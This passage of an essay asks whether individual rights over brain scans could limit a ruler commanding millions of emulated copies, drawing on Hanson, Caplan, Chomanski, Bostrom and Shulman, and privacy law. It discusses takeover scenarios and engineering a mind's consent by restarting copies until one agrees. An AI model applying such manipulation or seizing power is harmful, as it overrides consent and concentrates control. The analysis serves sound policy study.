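Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation through open science and free software, provided owners can secure their computers. Open tools would let many firms and countries run scans, and a source person who disliked one firm's terms could go to another. If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous. Thieves would then have working software for any scan they stole.

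### Property as a limit on rulers

The idea that widespread ownership limits rulers is much older than computing. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), the English political theorist James Harrington argued that power follows the ownership of land. He thought a country with one dominant landlord would be an absolute monarchy, and one whose people shared the land widely would be a republic.

The American law professor Charles Reich gave the argument a modern form in *The New Property* (1964). He observed that Americans increasingly depended on things the government handed out, such as licences, contracts, jobs and benefits, and that officials could attach conditions to them or take them away. One of his examples was Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who had paid into Social Security for 19 years. The government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and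 it stopped his old-age benefits. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his benefits in 1960.

Reich thought property protected people from this sort of pressure because an owner need not explain what she does with it, while an official who wants to interfere must give a reason. He wanted the law to give people similar security in many of the benefits they received from the state.

A copy on rented hardware would be more vulnerable than Nestor, because its host could end or suspend its life by withdrawing support. Few copies would refuse an order under that threat. Reich's argument is therefore a good reason to adopt Sandberg's proposal, even though Sandberg made it to protect the emulations themselves. A copy with secure hardware could refuse an order and keep running. A source person with a secure veto could likewise turn down a ministry without giving a reason.

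The standard objection is that a few people can end up owning most of the property even if every sale is voluntary. Reich accepted that defenders of private property in the industrial age had often been defending arbitrary private power over other people. Harrington wanted the law to limit estates to land worth £2,000 a year. A comparable rule for scans might limit the share of all running copies that any one buyer could license.

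Scans would be easier to accumulate than labour. An employer has to keep buying labour, because a worker who sells one day's work can still withhold the next. A source person who sells her scan outright has nothing left to withhold, and the buyer can keep using the scan long after her death.

### What the case depends on

Scan rights can spread power only if people keep the rights to their own scans. If outright sales were allowed, the rights of eight billion people could end up with a few owners. Licences that expire, or that the person scanned can revoke, would force buyers to come back and bargain again.

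The case also requires many people to refuse a buyer who could replace any one of them. A definition that Chomanski borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis helps explain why this is difficult. One party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski applies this to emulations at the mercy of whoever runs them. A scan right is meant to make a would-be ruler similarly dependent on source people who can refuse.

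But as Chomanski points out, a ruler becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers rises. A ruler who can approach eight billion people does not depend much on any one of them. To get its 10,000 licences, the ministry would need agreement from only about one person in 800,000, and it would need that many licences only if nobody offered more than 100 copies. Without that limit, one supplier could be enough. Hanson told Gizmodo that you could train one good lawyer and make a billion copies.

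Individual ownership of brain scans is a weaker check on power than it appears, unless the owners act together or the law limits how many copies each may license. Their right to refuse also matters little to a ruler who can use AI instead.

A source person who finds unlicensed copies of herself at work also needs a judge who will order them freed and officials who will carry out the order, even if the offender is their own government. They would have to act quickly. If the judge took thirty days to rule, a million copies running at five times human speed would do more than 400,000 person-years of work in that time.

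## The case for tradable rights and competing protectors

A source person who must wait thirty days for a judge has nobody else to turn to. Supporters of a market in protection would let her and each of her copies hire a firm to act for them, and replace it if it failed. To pay for this, they would also let people sell licences and borrow against future wages. Chomanski makes the fullest argument for competing protectors, and Hanson's 1994 essay explains how copies might come to have an income. Chomanski wanted to protect emulations from their makers and Hanson was forecasting an economy, so neither was trying to limit rulers.

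### What makes a copy vulnerable

Chomanski treats vulnerability, in Vrousalis's sense, as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable when they need the thing less, when more independent suppliers offer it, or when rules limit a supplier's freedom to refuse. A copy will always need computing power and can't reduce that need much. Sandberg's proposal for legal protection relies on rules, while Chomanski has more confidence in additional suppliers.

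He uses a thought experiment to ask when it is acceptable to put someone in such a position. A genie offers to let a man called Balthasar pick one frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, and to grow it into a child with good prospects. The child will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar, and only him, change the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child at the press of a button.

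In the first version of the story, everyone always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks the genie is allowed to make the offer and Balthasar is allowed to accept it, because nobody will ever misuse the device. In the second version, people are selfish and often enjoy causing pain, so both acts are wrong. The child is equally vulnerable in both versions, and only the likely behaviour of other people differs. Chomanski concludes that whether scientists are allowed to create emulations depends largely on what others will probably do with their power over the emulations.

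That test is too lenient for anyone worried about concentrated control. Republican political philosophers, who consider a person unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, would object that even the just Balthasar is the child's master. A kind ruler with a switch over a million workers can still decide what all of them do. Chomanski's test would fail a ruler who mistreats copies but could pass one who treats them well and uses them to govern everybody else.

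### Protectors that a copy can leave

Most real people are neither just nor cruel, and Chomanski assumes that they mainly follow their own interests. He objects to Sandberg's safeguards on this basis, asking why we should count on the enforcers to put emulations first if we can't count on the creators to do so. He has the same doubt about child-protection services and research review boards, and he suspects that voters would not bother to correct officials who neglected emulations.

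This objection is too strong when applied to law in general. Courts staffed by ordinary people do protect others from kidnappers, partly because the judge has nothing to gain from the kidnapping. The objection is more convincing against a monopoly, because a copy whose only protector is lazy or corrupt cannot switch to another.

Chomanski proposes letting emulations buy protection. If they can do useful work, they can earn money, and they would presumably spend some of it on security. Protection firms would compete for their business, and a dissatisfied emulation could switch firms. The firms would also have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each one is a potential customer. Chomanski gives three answers to the objection that a laboratory might work in secret: secrecy would hamper any system of protection, a large staff is hard to keep quiet, and the firms would be paid to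 find clues such as unusual energy use. He also suggests that emulations could choose among countries in a similar way.

The agencies' staff would be as self-interested as anyone else. Chomanski accepts this because he relies on customers being able to leave an agency, rather than on the character of the people who run it.

### How a loan would pay for a copy

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson argues that she might agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. If wages were high enough, the copy would need no starting money, because a lender could buy its hardware and the copy would repay the loan from its earnings.

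Suppose that repayments, power and upkeep cost $80,000 a year, and that the lawyer thinks a copy's life is worth living if it has another $20,000 to spend. She will agree to more copies as long as each can earn at least

$80,000 + $20,000 = $100,000 a year.

At $200 an hour, a copy working 2,000 hours a year would earn $400,000, so she would agree to many copies, each of which would push the wage down a little. Another lawyer might need only $5,000 beyond the hardware costs. His copies could keep multiplying until the wage fell to $85,000 a year, long after she had stopped agreeing to more of hers. Hanson expects even a few such people to bring wages close to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

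So an employer could assemble an enormous workforce without forcing anyone. Hanson's book-length forecast, *The Age of Em* (2016), adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. At a wage of $85,000 a year, an employer who enslaved a copy would still pay $80,000 for its hardware and save only $5,000. Few firms would risk prosecution for that, but a ruler might, because a copy that cannot refuse orders is worth more to a ruler than the wages saved.

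The loan is also why this view needs tradable rights. A copy that could not promise part of its future wages would find it hard to borrow, and only copies with rich backers could afford to exist. Hanson suggests that lenders might lend to a copy family as a whole, or refuse credit to any copy whose relative had deliberately defaulted. Either practice would make lending safer but would make it harder for a copy to flee a bad employer, because if it then stopped paying, it could ruin the credit of a million relatives.

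Hanson gives a commercial reason for a family to centralise its decisions about copying. A trained mind resembles software, which is expensive to develop and cheap to duplicate. If a family spent $10 million training one copy as a tax specialist, it would need to charge well above the cost of running each further copy to recover that money. If every copy were free to make more, they would undercut one another until the price was too low to repay the training. Some families might therefore let one office decide how many copies to make.

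That arrangement would deal with the buyer who is refused by 999 copies and then finds a thousandth who is willing. But it would also put one office in charge of the supply of perhaps a million workers. A would-be ruler would then need to win over or capture only that office, instead of persuading the copies one by one.

### Why Hanson advises integration

Hanson considers whether emulations might refuse to repay their loans and seize power by force. He compares this to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall people. Many groups could take over if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they killed the tall people tonight, somebody might kill the blond people next week. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations. Slaves and other sharply segregated classes have also rebelled.

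He therefore advises letting emulations live and work among ordinary people, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the seas, and thinks it might be especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property. On the market view, this integration gives humans a selfish reason to respect a copy's rights, because a human who owns shares in firms that lend to copies gains from their work and loses if they revolt.

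The comparison with short people is weaker for copy families. Short people have little in common except height, but Hanson himself expects copies to trust their families more than identical twins trust each other today. A million copies with the same memories and habits might find it easy to act together even if they all had human friends.

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson describes his forecast as a baseline with little regulation, the case economists usually study first, rather than a policy proposal. His opponent, the bioethicist James Hughes, fears that inequalities of wealth and power would grow far more extreme and become harder to correct through politics. A market in protection would face the same problem, because the copies able to pay the most would be the best protected.

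### Whether a copy can pay and leave

Before a copy can buy protection, it must receive its wages, contact an agency and be able to move. Whoever holds its hardware controls all of this, and can keep the money, block the messages or pause the copy before it signs anything. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), expects that humans will at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake. His dispute with Hanson over slavery, also on Econlib, is largely about whether copies would be free to quit.

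Rented computing is the nearest existing market to hosting a copy, and it gives little reason to expect that a copy could easily change hosts. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that competition was not working well. According to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, and Amazon and Microsoft each held between 30% and 40% of the British market in 2024. Some customers may stay because they are content. But a copy may find it harder to leave than these businesses do, since it might have no bank account or lawyer, and its host could pause it if it considered leaving.

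A copy moves to a new host when that host starts its file and the old host deletes the original. If the old host keeps the file, it can restart the copy as if it had never left. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that rapid AI progress could bring, suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that object to being reloaded. A protector would have to check that the old host had complied, because the copy could not check for itself.

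Chomanski has a partial answer for cases where an emulation is the same person as its source. That person could contract with an agency before the scan, while still free to choose among agencies. The contract could require the host, employer and lender to be different firms, and have the employer pay wages through the agency. Then no single firm could both cut off a copy's money and switch it off. The agency would already be watching when the first copy woke, so the copy would not have to seek help from inside a machine run by a hostile host.

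A stronger answer is to give copies ownership of the hardware they run on. *Against Coercion* (2026), which concerns AI systems rather than emulations, proposes that the law give an AI ownership of its trained parameters and the computers it needs to exist. The AI could not give up that ownership, just as a person cannot give up the right to bodily integrity. Applied to copies, the rule would remove the host's leverage but would conflict with Hanson's loans. Hanson imagines that a copy that ran out of money would face eviction from its brain and body. If lenders could never take the hardware, they would charge more or refuse to lend, and fewer copies would be created.

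Lawmakers might compromise by letting a lender claim part of a copy's wages but never turn the copy off. Loans would then cost more than in Hanson's forecast, and the number of copies would grow more slowly, which might be a benefit for anyone worried about concentrated control.

None of this helps a copy that has no income because it is already captive. Chomanski's proposal for animal emulations could help here. Since an emulated dog can't sign a contract, he would let outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. A firm could search for captive human copies on the same terms and take its fee from the offender. He notes that such firms would earn more when there was more abuse, and suggests that companies insuring emulation makers against lawsuits might help limit that incentive.

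Even a free copy might have little to spend. *The Age of Em* predicts that once about 1,000 people's scans are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to the emulated minds, almost all wages will fall to at most roughly four times the cost of renting hardware. If hardware costs $80,000 a year, a copy might have anywhere from almost nothing to about $240,000 left over. If capable AI comes first, many copies might not earn enough to cover their hardware, and the agencies would have few customers.

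Pooling is the best reply to poverty. Hanson expects copy families to buy goods and negotiate over labour as units. If each of a million copies paid $100 a year, the family would have

1,000,000 × $100 = $100 million

to spend on protection. But a copy that relied on the family's contract could not easily leave the agency its relatives had chosen, and it might have no defence if the abuser were the family's own leadership.

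These replies make the market view workable, but each depends on a law that the market did not create. Competition can improve protection once copies have secure control of their wages and some way to leave their hardware, but it can't give them that control. The market view therefore first needs something like Sandberg's legal protection, enforced by the kind of people Chomanski distrusts. The same rights could also increase concentration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights for digital people could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. A copy family free to own property and make contracts could buy hardware until it dominated the market.

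### Whether the protectors would merge or collude

Economists have argued for decades about whether private protection firms would stay separate, mostly in debates over whether a society could do without a state. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman wrote that two or three agencies covering the United States might be able to conspire. If there were 10,000, the customers of any group that began to act like a government would hire someone else to protect them from it. He guessed that the number would be nearer 10,000, because even an agency serving one million people would be far larger than was efficient. Caplan quoted the passage on Econlib in 2005, and Friedman commented that size probably helps more in violent conflict than in enforcing rights. The number of agencies that survive may therefore depend on how often they have to fight.

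The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that having many protection firms would be enough to prevent collusion. The firms have to deal with one another because their customers have disputes. *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (Cowen and Sutter, 2005) describes a case where a customer of one agency, Able, accuses a customer of another, Baker. Each agency can press its side or back down, and a fight costs more than the dispute is worth. The two stable outcomes are that Baker gives way or that Able does. Nothing in the game favours the injured party, and customers will gradually move to agencies that win, so the market will tend to concentrate.

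Arbitration would avoid this, but the agencies must agree on who belongs, who arbitrates and how to punish a member that ignores a ruling. Cowen and Sutter point out that members can then use these agreements against newcomers. If the members refuse to arbitrate with a new agency, it must either fight constantly or keep backing down, and it will struggle to keep customers either way. Their real-world example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. It later used its rule-making power to limit players' pay to tuition, room and board.

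Caplan had already given the best reply to Cowen in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan, 1993), which distinguishes boycotts that profit each firm from those that profit only the industry as a whole. An agency gains by refusing to deal with thieves, who might rob it, but loses by refusing to deal with an honest rival, since it gives up a profitable arrangement so that its competitors can charge more. Firms would therefore be able to exclude criminals but not competitors. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, developed this into a general distinction between cooperation that enforces itself and cooperation that does not.

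Cowen and Sutter accept that fixing prices is harder than arranging arbitration, but they think keeping out newcomers may be easier than Caplan supposes. An agency that backed down to a newcomer might lose customers to members that stood firm, so refusing to back down could be in its interest.

The balance looks worse for emulations than for people. Caplan is optimistic partly because he expects protection firms to be only loosely connected, since most crime is local and no two cases are quite alike. But a stolen scan can cross the world, and the main question about any copy would always be whether it had permission to run. Agencies would want a shared register of licences so they could check this quickly. Caplan thinks networks that own such a common resource, like Visa with its central computer, are better able to discipline their members. An agency expelled from the register could not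 prove that its customers' copies were legitimate, so few customers would stay.

Chomanski's remedy also requires the agencies to be independent of one another. If Hanson is right that copies of one person could fill much of a profession, 10,000 agencies might all employ copies of the same lawyer. The agencies would formally be competitors, but their lawyers would have identical loyalties, and an offer that persuaded one might well persuade the rest.

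*Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson, 2000) proposes a compromise in which private firms make and enforce law, while a central government handles national defence and stops the firms from colluding. The government would have a narrower job than running the whole system of protection, and so fewer chances to abuse its power. For scans, an antitrust authority could cap any agency's share of copies and keep the register open to newcomers.

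Hanson thought a government might keep to this narrow role if the public regarded anything more as illegitimate. That attitude would only weakly restrain a ministry that wanted a million copies for itself, because the ministry could get them more easily by letting friendly agencies merge.

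## The case that individual consent cannot check power

The personal veto and the market in protection both assume that a source person's yes or no is worth protecting. Critics doubt that consent can limit a ruler even when the law protects it well. They draw on three debates that were not originally about scan rights. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a buyer could manufacture a digital mind's agreement. Caplan expects most people to see no reason to ask copies for agreement at all, which Hanson disputes. Privacy law scholars argue that one person's choice about their own data often settles matters for people who had no choice.

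### Consent that the buyer has engineered

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. But they call such consent "not reliably sufficient" to protect even minds as capable as a human adult, partly because somebody may have engineered the consent.

A recruiter who fails to persuade a human has to live with the refusal, because the human remembers the conversation. A copy can be persuaded by trial and error. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies would let an attacker run experiments to find a mind's psychological weak points, then use the results on its whole copy family. Suppose that a ministry may run one trial copy of the engineer and wants her agreement to police work. Each time the copy refuses, the ministry restores it to its saved state and tries a different pitch. If each pitch has one chance in a hundred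 of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The copy that finally agrees remembers hearing only one pitch, so it believes it chose freely. The ministry can then use the same pitch on every copy it starts from that saved state, and nearly all of them will probably agree. The ministry could also edit a copy's motives before asking, which would be even quicker.

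A well-drafted scan right could block much of this. The engineer's licence could forbid restarting a copy that has refused an offer, and her veto over alteration would rule out the edits. Bostrom and Shulman suggest similar safeguards, including stricter standards for informed consent and limits on some kinds of mental modification. They also say we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

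A deeper difficulty, which no licence can fully remove, is that people developed the idea of consent among others whose motives nobody had designed. When someone takes an unpleasant job, their agreement is some evidence that the pay is worth it to them, but it is evidence of very little if the employer also chose what they want. This objection applies most strongly to minds that engineers design from scratch. An unedited emulation would begin with the motives of a human adult, including a dislike of being ordered about, so its refusal would still be meaningful.

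But a buyer who cannot edit minds can still select them. Bostrom and Shulman's other worry is that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if the market rewarded compliance. Suppose that 999 source people each license 100 copies and insist that the copies may resign, while one more person licenses a million copies and asks for nothing. The workforce would be

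(999 × 100) + 1,000,000 = 1,099,900 copies,

and about 91% of them would descend from the one person who set no conditions. Almost every source person insisted on the right to resign, yet almost no copy has it. The ministry did not have to deceive, threaten or edit anyone.

### Public limits on copying

Bostrom and Shulman would therefore add public rules that apply whatever the source person has agreed to. The most important would regulate how digital minds reproduce. They argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either limit the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. A universal basic income would also need such limits, because the number of claimants could grow within months instead of generations. Regulators would also have to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives, since the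 firms and states that create minds may lack a parent's sympathies.

A cap on copies per source person would change the example above. If the law allowed at most 1,000 copies of each person, the person who set no conditions would supply 1,000 of 100,900 copies, or about 1%. The cap is a partial form of inalienability, because nobody could license more copies than that at any price.

A cap would have little effect if people could run extra copies at home. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to regulate any hardware that could run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They also propose that nobody should build autonomous AI security or military forces without joint supervision by several stakeholders and active measures to prevent a coup. Because punishment might not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties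 may have to target the group's goals or its creator.

These measures address concentrated control more directly than a scan right does, but they give the regulator great power. An agency that decides how many copies may exist and can inspect every suitable computer would be a tempting target for capture. A government planning a takeover might exempt itself from the cap, but 10,000 separate refusals would be harder to get around, which is a reason to keep the personal veto alongside public limits. Bostrom and Shulman themselves thought it premature to call for government regulation when they wrote.

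### Caplan's prediction that copies would be slaves

Caplan and Hanson argued about slavery in a series of 2016 blog posts, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

He begins by arguing that people would feel little sympathy for emulations. In his view, empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate, so people feel only a little of it for other mammals. He thinks most people would not see emulations as human, and that legal systems would follow. In a later post on Econlib, he said he expected people to treat emulations worse than animals and more like video game characters. His evidence includes episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that someone is a machine, but these are better evidence of what screenwriters imagine than of how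 voters would react.

Caplan argues that if neither law nor conscience protects the copies, an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave them is ignorance of what they can do. In an earlier Econlib post, he explained that an owner who threatened to execute every slave who produced less than the 90th percentile would have to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. Owners who could not tell laziness from inability therefore had a reason to offer rewards as well as threats.

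Copying would let an employer find out how much a person can do. The employer could start a few dozen copies of that person, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and record what they achieved. Every later copy would begin with the same ability, so the employer would know how much to demand and could punish anything less. The employer would seldom need to carry out the threat, because the copies could always meet the target.

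Caplan argues that terror can work for more than simple labour. He cites the scientists who quickly built Stalin's nuclear weapons, though they could not leave and worked in fear of death. This is a single case, and fear was probably not their only motive.

Finally, he expects human control to last. Owners would choose docile people to copy, so organised rebellion would be unlikely, and treating the copies better would cost more as the emulation economy grew.

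Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and if they are not, he considers this a great outcome in which humans are rich and safe. But an obedient army is just as dangerous to everyone else if its soldiers feel nothing, so anyone worried about concentrated control should be less relaxed than he is.

His point about sympathy is a weaker objection to a scan right held by a living human. Legislators who care nothing for emulations may still want to stop companies from copying a voter's brain without permission. But scanning kills the source person, and if the law does not recognise her copies as people, the right can pass only to a representative such as an heir, who might care mainly about the licence fees.

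### Hanson's reply

In *The Future of Slavery* (Overcoming Bias, 2016), Hanson treats slavery as a bundle of rights over another person's pain, actions and income. Owners took full control for work such as rowing a galley, mining silver or picking cotton, where they could see the output and use pain to force it. For domestic service and skilled trades, they more often let slaves make decisions and keep some earnings, because the work depended on attention and goodwill. In a third arrangement, which resembles debt, the person owes payments but chooses their own job and home.

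Hanson expects emulations' jobs to be even more complex than today's, so full control would usually be inefficient. Debt would give investors most of what they wanted without harming motivation as slavery does. An emulation who became poor could also stay free by running more slowly, which costs less. Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend money frightening them. Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test* (Overcoming Bias, 2016) that docile workers are poorly suited to jobs that need creativity, initiative or persuasion.

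Hanson also wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen pointed out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the second figure is wrong. Slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. This weakens the reassurance, because it suggests that slavery can spread very widely where the main kind of work suits it.

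Hansen raises a related problem for the claim that debt would replace slavery. Hanson had mentioned credit market failures as one possible reason Southern owners did not turn their slaves into debtors. But historians have found that the South had well-developed credit markets, which owners used to buy slaves. That leaves the explanation Hanson thought more plausible, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

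His remaining argument, in *Caplan Debate Status* (Overcoming Bias, 2016), is that because scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He imagines them as high earners at the peak of their careers who live in a world that forbids slavery and could demand good terms.

They could not enforce those terms after their deaths, however, and they might not set the pattern for long. Hanson expects the next people scanned to be the most promising young children, who could not give informed consent to being destroyed. He also admits he can't offer much assurance that attitudes towards slavery would stay the same. If the law came to allow slavery, he writes, copies of even one productive slave "could fill a whole slave sector".

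### Which premises matter

The economists Caplan and Hanson agree on more than their tone suggests. Caplan's argument about terror applies only to workers who are not free to quit. If every copy had an enforced legal right to leave, even an employer who knew exactly what a copy could do would have to offer it acceptable terms. Hanson's argument requires either that the existing ban on slavery survive or that most employers want work that slaves do badly.

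The speed of emulations affects both arguments. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey objected that if a human owner checked once a day, three or four years would pass for ordinary copies between checks, much as shipowners once lost sight of sailors on long voyages. The owner would then find it hard to know how well the copies worked. But if the first emulations run at only about five times human speed, as the earlier estimate suggests, a daily check would cover about five days of work. Caplan's information argument is therefore stronger for slow emulations than for the very fast ones Hanson described.

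Slower emulations would also make human control last longer. Caplan had argued that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in one human year would be around 40%. That figure implies about a hundred generations:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

Emulations running at five times human speed would live through only a fifth of a 25-year generation in one calendar year, so the same assumption would give a chance of about 0.1%. Hanson's estimate was also high. After the two debated in October 2016, he clarified in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation was no more than 30%.

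Both men were mostly discussing what would make money. But a ruler might accept less productive guards if they were more obedient, and Hanson gives advancing on a simple front line as an example of work suited to full control. His economic argument is therefore less reassuring about armies than about law firms.

### How one person's disclosure affects others

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) describe a "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people who agree to disclose information force a result on the majority. Their argument would hold even if every copy were free to quit and nobody tampered with its mind.

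Their example is the American retailer Target. Some customers had told the company they were pregnant by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts found the shopping habits that distinguished these customers from everyone else, then searched for the same habits in other customers' records. This let them identify women who were probably pregnant but had never told the company. The more representative the consenting group becomes, the less a company loses when somebody else refuses.

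*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) uses two versions of a story to explain why stronger individual rights may not help. In the first, police photograph a prisoner called Adam, and a company uses pictures of his tattoo to train software that identifies gang members. Officers later use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A right to refuse would probably protect both men, because Adam would use it. In the second version, Adam regrets his time in a gang and posts the pictures voluntarily, hoping they will help identify other members. The police still detain Ben, even though Adam's rights are intact.

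Viljoen calls Adam's dealings with the company a vertical relation, and his connection to Ben and everyone else with that tattoo a horizontal one. Most privacy law regulates only the vertical relation, but the horizontal one can involve far more people. About 270,000 people downloaded an app that supplied data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Through their social networks, the firm obtained the profiles of about 87 million people, or roughly 320 for each person who installed the app.

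Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, adds two practical objections. People have too little time to use their rights against every organisation that holds their data, since reading the relevant privacy notices alone would take more than 200 hours a year. They also know too little about future uses to weigh an immediate benefit against a vague risk. Solove would keep these rights but thinks they can be at most a "supporting actor". He considers it more achievable to bring the whole system of data use under control than to give individuals control.

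### How far the comparison with scans holds

The engineer who licenses a million copies of herself to a ministry is in Adam's position, and the protesters those copies disperse are in Ben's. The protesters have no contract with the ministry and no right over her scan. Making her consent better informed, better paid or easier to revoke helps them only if she chooses to act on their behalf. Because a scan right is almost entirely a vertical protection, it does little about concentrated control, which harms third parties.

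A scan would also contain a lot about other people. Solove observes that nobody can write an autobiography without revealing facts about parents, friends and colleagues. A scan of a dissident's sister could hold decades of private conversations, and the secret police could question one copy of her after another until one talked. By giving permission, she would expose the dissident, who would have no say in her decision.

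In other ways a scan differs from ordinary data. Target could use its registry to learn something about a customer who had stayed silent, but nobody could run the engineer's colleague from a scan of the engineer. If the colleague refuses to be scanned, he keeps his own mind and memories out of the ministry's hands, except where others share them. That matters if the ministry wants him in particular, perhaps because he knows how to shut down the power grid, but much less if any competent engineer would do. For replaceable labour, the comparison with Target understates the problem, because Target needed data from many customers to find a pattern, while a single scan can be a complete worker.

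Solove's objection about time is weaker at the moment of scanning, because a person would face a single serious decision and could take months over it and hire a lawyer. The burden would return afterwards, when somebody had to check what thousands of copies were doing around the world. Copies can also object, which data such as Adam's photographs cannot. A copy of the engineer might refuse to help the police, unless her employer had selected or altered her for obedience.

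Barocas and Nissenbaum base their remedy on medicine, where expert peers and a review board must judge that a study's likely value justifies its risks before a researcher can ask patients for consent. A similar board could review large licences for brain scans and assess how much power the buyer would gain, which the seller has little reason to consider. Delaware's new rule that consent alone cannot justify a sale of sensitive data is a small step in this direction.

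Some people will call such rules paternalistic. Solove himself once warned, in a passage quoted by Tech Liberation, that regulation which sidesteps consent "denies people the freedom to make choices". That is a good reason not to stop the engineer from selling merely because she might regret it. It is a weaker objection to limiting how many copies one ministry may run, because that limit protects the people the copies might be used against.

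Viljoen would give such decisions to democratic institutions, which could represent people like Ben. Those institutions would need to settle who may vote before mass copying of scans began. If they waited, and every copy had a vote, the ministry's million copies could help decide whether it may have more.

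## Whether one willing person is enough

The ministry in the earlier examples could make all of its million copies from one person's scan, so it needs only one qualified person to agree, however many others refuse. A law could therefore give everyone the same right over their own scan and still leave most people with no influence over how many copies a ruler commands.

### The chance that somebody accepts

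Suppose that N people are qualified for a job, and that each would accept unlimited copying with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that they all refuse is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is 0.001, then 999 people in every 1,000 would refuse. With 100 qualified people, the ministry has about a 10% chance of finding a seller. With 10,000, its chance is above 99.99%. The ministry had trouble keeping a plot secret among 10,000 people because one of them would probably talk, but the same arithmetic helps it find a seller. The chance that all 10,000 refuse reaches 50% only if no more than about one person in 14,400 is willing to sell, and few moral rules have that much support.

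In most trades, N is larger than the number of people who already have the skill. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that if a trade paid well enough, somebody would make copies intending to learn it. Suppose that the training takes ten years of 2,000 hours each, on hardware that costs $40 an hour. The bill is

10 × 2,000 × $40 = $800,000,

or 80 cents per copy if the ministry then makes a million. If every engineer refused, the ministry could train a willing accountant.

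Some people might set no terms for the use of their scans. Hanson predicted in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that some emulations would offer themselves as "open source ems", free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. Because anyone could copy it, a single such emulation could supply every buyer.

A ruler would also want obedience. On Econlib (2016), Caplan objected that if buyers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, they will pick humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is skilled enough, one in 1,000 is willing and one in 1,000 is sufficiently docile. If these traits are independent, the world contains

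8,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 8

people with all three, which is seven more than the ministry needs.

The traits may not be independent, however. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, found that docility belongs to a group of passive traits that go with neuroticism and less openness to new experience. Neurotic people tend to be less productive, so people who are both skilled and docile may be rarer than multiplying the traits' frequencies would suggest. But a ministry looking for guards could accept less skill.

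### When refusals are linked

People often refuse for shared reasons, such as a religious teaching or a scandal that everyone has heard about, so independence is a doubtful assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a strong taboo against unlimited copying takes hold. If it does, only one person in a million is willing, and if it does not, two in 1,000 are. The average is still about one in 1,000. Among 10,000 qualified people, the ministry has about a 1% chance of finding a seller under the taboo and is almost certain to find one without it, so its overall chance is

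0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% ≈ 50%.

The link cuts the ministry's chance from near certainty to one half. But the taboo either stops the ministry or fails, and in the half of cases where it fails, the scan right does almost nothing to stop the ministry.

Source people could also organise. Hanson's forecast of falling wages requires only "a few" willing emulations, but a footnote in the 1994 essay defines that as enough of them that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high. Fifty surgeons who know one another might manage such a conspiracy, as performers' unions already try to do over digital replicas of their members. Fifty thousand engineers probably could not. The better the pact holds, the more the ministry will pay somebody to break it. A defector who charged only $1 an hour for a million copies would receive

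$1 × 2,000 hours × 1,000,000 = $2 billion a year.

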